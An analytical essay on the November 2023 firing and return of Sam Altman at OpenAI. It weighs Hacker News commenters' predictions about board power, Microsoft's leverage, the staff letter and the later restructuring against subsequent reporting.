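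In April 2026, after more than 100 interviews, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described in The New Yorker about 70 pages of Slack messages that Sutskever had compiled. eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* reported that the messages accompanied an allegation that Altman had misled the board about internal safety protocols. That matches Toner's account. The article also reported that OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, had received far less than the 20 percent of computing power the company had promised it. Sutskever had helped lead that team, so he had reason to quarrel over safety even if the board acted for other reasons.

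These accounts support the users who took "not consistently candid" literally and, in part, those who suspected a struggle over board seats. They also support a narrower version of the safety explanation, a dispute over whether the board could trust Altman's reports on safety. None of them attributes the firing to a crime, a personal scandal or a secret deal with Microsoft.

Sutskever gave his testimony for Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, accused the company and its leaders of betraying its founding agreement for profit. Twelve former employees had supported the suit in 2025 with a brief that called Altman "a person of low integrity". They said he had lied to staff about agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing the company. Their account is evidence about his honesty with employees, not with the board. At the trial in spring 2026, the judge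 excluded testimony on whether AI threatens humanity. On May 18 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether Altman had been honest with the directors who fired him.

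## Microsoft, the staff and who controlled OpenAI

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but five days after they did, he was on his way back and most of them were giving up their seats. Hacker News users had been arguing since the first weekend about whether anyone could force such a reversal, mostly in the thread on the resignations of Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor. Some thought the firing was final because nobody had authority over the board. Others expected Microsoft to decide the outcome because it supplied OpenAI's money and computers.

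### Votes, money and computing power

The user cthalupa argued most persistently that Microsoft had no legal power over the board. When andrewstuart wrote that Satya Nadella had been humiliated and would be furious, cthalupa asked what mechanism Nadella had to do anything about it, because "there is not a higher power than the board of the non-profit". thawab could not understand how a company that had paid so much had no seat on the board. cthalupa replied that a seat had never been on offer and that Microsoft had invested anyway.

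cthalupa was right about the law, but others on the same side overstated the case. CPLX insisted that OpenAI had no investors because it was a nonprofit. The nonprofit had none, but the subsidiary had several, including Microsoft and the venture capital firms Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive Capital. michpoch thought the nonprofit was in charge because it owned most of the for-profit company. In fact it owned the entity that managed the subsidiary, so it could give orders no matter how the profits were divided.

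Commenters on the other side made bigger mistakes. andrewstuart wrote that Microsoft had paid $50 billion for half of OpenAI. Bloomberg put the investment at $13 billion, about a quarter of that. The press usually reported a 49 percent stake, but Microsoft said in December 2023 that it owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of its profits. egberts1 wondered about the nonprofit's "hidden" shareholders, but nonprofits have no shareholders.

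DannyBee had a better argument for Microsoft's power, based on computers rather than shares. Microsoft owned the computers OpenAI used, and replacing them would take years even with enough money, because Nvidia could not make chips fast enough. If part of the investment consisted of computing credits, OpenAI might also depend on Microsoft's good faith to provide machines when it needed them. cthalupa called this "a good point in a vacuum" but doubted that Microsoft could legally withhold the machines. Many of them were running OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own products, so a cutoff would hurt Microsoft too. cthalupa thought Microsoft would more likely invest less in future.

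That would have hurt OpenAI, which needed billions of dollars to train each new generation of models. Microsoft was less exposed. reissbaker pointed out that Microsoft had the right to run GPT-4 on its own cloud service, Azure, and could keep selling access if OpenAI collapsed. During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the rights, the people and the computing power to carry on without OpenAI, and that "we are below them, above them, around them". He was trying to reassure customers and shareholders, and he was exaggerating about the people. The researchers who had built GPT-4 worked for OpenAI, and Microsoft would have them only if they chose to join.

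### Three forecasts

mirzap made the best forecast in the thread, predicting that "the board will be fired, and Sam and the team will return". mirzap probably wrote this before the press reported any talks. When asked who could fire a charity's board, mirzap conceded that formally nobody could, but thought the directors might resign under pressure from the public and investors. That is close to what happened, though mirzap did not foresee the pressure from the staff. klohto was certain that the directors would not resign, but three of the four did.

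mirzap was also wrong about Adam D'Angelo, whom he blamed for the firing and thought unfit to sit on any board again. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed. In a later comment mirzap compared Altman to Steve Jobs, who had also returned to the company that pushed him out. Jobs was away from Apple for more than a decade.

andrewstuart offered an "absolute" guarantee that Microsoft was in charge and that the board and Ilya Sutskever would "all be gone within a month". On Sunday he came back to the thread with Bloomberg's article on Nadella's role in the talks, evidently feeling vindicated. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever did lose their board seats well within the month, but D'Angelo did not, and Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024. He was hardly active, though. The pseudonymous writer Gwern lists a 2023 report whose headline described him as "invisible at the company".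 andrewstuart also said he would be surprised if Altman returned, because Altman was now free to start a competitor and own a large part of it. So the user who was surest of Microsoft's power did not expect the outcome that Nadella was working for.

toomuchtodo asked whether Microsoft could hire Altman and the people who had left, give them computing power, and slowly withdraw from its agreement with OpenAI as their models caught up. The replies treated this as hypothetical, so toomuchtodo almost certainly wrote before Nadella announced such an offer late on Sunday night. LightMachine could not see why Altman would accept when he could easily raise money for a company of his own. toomuchtodo replied that he would have to weigh shares in a new company against a large grant of Microsoft stock and a place where everything already worked. Elsewhere in the thread, GaryNumanVevo doubted that a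 new company could find enough chips, because OpenAI had depended on discounted computing from Azure.

toomuchtodo got the offer right but expected it to replace OpenAI, since a nonprofit board seemed so hard to put under pressure. Altman never took the job. Microsoft did carry out a similar plan with another startup four months later, when it hired two of the founders of Inflection and most of its staff.

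The three researchers whose resignations had prompted the thread also came back, so the loss that had alarmed suziemanul lasted less than a week. In May 2024, Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

### Was it a coup?

Some users accepted that the board could fire Altman but thought it had done so illegitimately. In the resignations thread, username332211 thought the firing looked increasingly like a coup rather than a regular dismissal, because other people would not be resigning with Altman if he had really misbehaved. SpicyLemonZest replied that they might if nobody had told them what he had done.

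A coup normally means taking power unlawfully, and the directors had followed the bylaws. But WilmerHale noted in its review that they had given key stakeholders no advance notice. They had kept their own chairman out of the meeting and surprised the company's largest investor. This secrecy is probably why the word seemed right to so many people. In the thread on the board's infighting, one user instead called the firing a "countercoup" against Altman's attempt to force out Toner.

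The quarrel over the word came from a disagreement about what the directors owed to other people. minzi was tired of comments that treated OpenAI as an ordinary growth company, because its board "was not set up to care at all about shareholder value". A user in the infighting thread objected that most boards answer to somebody besides themselves, to prevent this kind of trouble. Another replied that a company's board answers to shareholders because the company exists partly for them, while a nonprofit's board answers to its mission and, if it strays, to the tax authorities. The reply left out the state attorneys general, who supervise charities and would have a large say in OpenAI's future.

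Investors had little to complain about, because OpenAI had warned them in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The staff had no vote either, but the directors could not pursue the mission without them. Shank argued in the resignations thread that if everyone left OpenAI for a new company of Altman's, it would probably have no cap on profits and none of the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft. Fluorescence asked why people did not blame Altman for that, arguing that taking the staff to a commercial venture would show he had never been sincere about the mission.

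That may be a fair judgment of Altman, but it would not have helped the directors. If they wanted to keep powerful AI under a nonprofit's control, they had to consider where the people who could build it would go, even if those people were wrong to leave.

### Microsoft's offer

Hacker News users disagreed about whether Microsoft was gaining or losing from the crisis. siva7 counted it among the winners because it already had OpenAI's technology and could now hire the staff "without guilt". resolutebat thought it was a loser because it had so much money in OpenAI. svnt hinted at a Microsoft plot, suggesting that tricking half of a nonprofit's board into a rash decision would be a cheap substitute for a hostile takeover. No evidence of such a plot has come out since. junto found the idea implausible because Nadella had just spent a week praising OpenAI's leadership, and the firing had made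 him look foolish and hurt the share price.

Nadella's post announcing that Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's two best-known leaders, would join Microsoft could be read as a rescue, a takeover or a move in the negotiations. In the same post, he promised to stay committed to the partnership with OpenAI and expressed confidence in the companies' joint product plans.

The takeover interpretation was plausible because Microsoft could have hired most of OpenAI's staff without buying the company. aidaman thought Nadella might see that OpenAI was weak, cut off its money and take what was left. konschubert doubted this would work, arguing that Microsoft lacked the culture for the most advanced AI research and would stifle whatever it absorbed. Many OpenAI employees turned out to have similar worries.

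Microsoft's offer put pressure on OpenAI's other investors, who now badly needed Altman back at OpenAI. Fortune (2023) called the venture capitalists perhaps the biggest losers then. Vinod Khosla had been ready to back a new company led by Altman and Brockman, but he could not do so if they worked at Microsoft, and without them his firm's stake in OpenAI might become worthless. The offer also gave the staff somewhere to go together, which made a mass resignation much more credible.

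Nadella told interviewers on Monday that he was willing to work with Altman at either company and that OpenAI's governance had to change. This best fits the view that the hiring announcement was a negotiating move, although he may well have been prepared to go through with it. Microsoft gained little formal power from the settlement. OpenAI gave it a non-voting observer seat on its board, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024.

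Regulators soon took up the question that had divided the thread, whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Gwern collected a headline from late 2023 about scrutiny in the United States and Britain. In March 2025 the British competition authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not acquired de facto control of it. By that standard, andrewstuart had overstated Microsoft's power, while cthalupa, who saw no way for Nadella to do anything, had understated it.

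### The staff letter and the share sale

The employees' letter of November 20 accused the directors of acting against the company's interests even after the firing. The signers wrote that OpenAI's leaders had worked around the clock to find a solution, and that the board had replaced Mira Murati as well within two days of the firing. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the letter as calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI".

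The threat was oddly worded, since the signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, but also that they would "take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. They wanted the directors to resign, including Sutskever, who had signed the letter himself. They also wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated and two new lead independent directors appointed, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd.

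In the resignations thread, cthalupa had been puzzled that others were so confident Altman could take OpenAI's talent with him, because Sutskever opposed Altman and the three researchers might only have wanted to escape the drama. The letter made that doubt hard to maintain, although it did not make clear why people had signed.

Money was an obvious motive. Employees were about to sell some of their holdings to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and those holdings might be worth nothing if the company collapsed. saberience had written that OpenAI's staff had no equity because it was a nonprofit, and rlt explained that they held stakes with a limited upside. According to The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, these were profit units, rights to a share of OpenAI's future profits. Some employees had sold units earlier in 2023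 at a valuation of about $27 billion. Units worth $1 million in that sale would have fetched about $3.2 million in the new one, if OpenAI had issued no more of them in between.

One user in the infighting thread respected the directors for standing up to "the capitalists" but said most of OpenAI's employees had turned out to be "pretty capitalistic too". Another blamed OpenAI's leaders for offering million-dollar pay packages at an organization that was supposed to be selfless.

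Later reporting supports part of this reading. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarizes Business Insider interviews in which current and former employees said they had not wanted to work at Microsoft. They thought it was slow and bureaucratic and feared losing money. The letter was partly a bluff, but the directors could not know how many signers meant it. Investors may also have been involved. The Fortune reporter understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter, but did not name the firm. Thrive Capital, one of the three firms with the most to lose, was also due to lead the share purchase.

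Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $1.6 billion of stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank, an average of up to $4 million each. OpenAI was by then worth $157 billion. Only people who had received their stock more than two years earlier could sell, so nearly all of those eligible had joined before the crisis, and many had probably signed the letter.

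Peer pressure is harder to measure. One online commenter compared the result to communist elections in which the party got 99 percent. If Altman was likely to come back, nobody would want to be among the few who had not asked for him. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team who did not sign, said there had been pressure to do so, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but complained that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them. This is puzzling, since the signers did ask for two independent directors, though they also suggested who these should be.

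There may have been more people like him. OpenAI barred former employees from ever criticizing it, and those who did could lose even equity they already owned, according to comments in *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*, a 2024 discussion. Until OpenAI dropped these terms that year, anyone who had signed reluctantly and later left had a strong financial reason to keep quiet about it.

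Some of the loyalty was still genuine. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first night, before there was a letter to sign or an offer from Microsoft. But an employee who distrusted Altman could also prefer his return to the end of the company. According to another headline in Gwern's list, from December 2023, senior employees had described him as psychologically abusive before the firing. Only 23 people refused to sign the letter, so some of those who had complained about him probably signed it.

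### The agreement and the new structure

Shortly before the agreement, a user in the infighting thread was sure that none of the directors would step down and that they would "cling to the positions on this rocketship for dear life", even if that meant blowing it up. Most of the directors left within days. Another user wrote that OpenAI's founders had designed its structure to keep investors from overriding the charter, and that "in hindsight it didn't work".

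The staff did not get everything they asked for. Taylor joined the board, but the second new seat went to Summers instead of Hurd, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman got his seat back only in March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review. One commenter on the news thought Altman had gained "a very strong grip on OpenAI" but badly damaged his reputation.

The nonprofit still controlled the company in December 2024, when OpenAI proposed turning the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in it but no longer control it. Opponents appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In April 2025, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell joined others in signing an open letter against the plan, Fortune reported. In May, after talks with both attorneys general,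 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new corporation, and Microsoft, now an ordinary shareholder, received about 27 percent. Employees and other investors held the rest, and their returns were no longer capped. Despite its minority stake, the foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them at any time, and this right does not shrink when OpenAI sells new shares.

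The users who said Microsoft's money could not buy it control of the board are still right about the law. But the foundation and the corporation have nearly the same directors, including Altman. The others could still vote to fire him, but they would then face a much larger staff than in 2023, with far more valuable shares, and shareholders who have not been told to think of their money as a donation.
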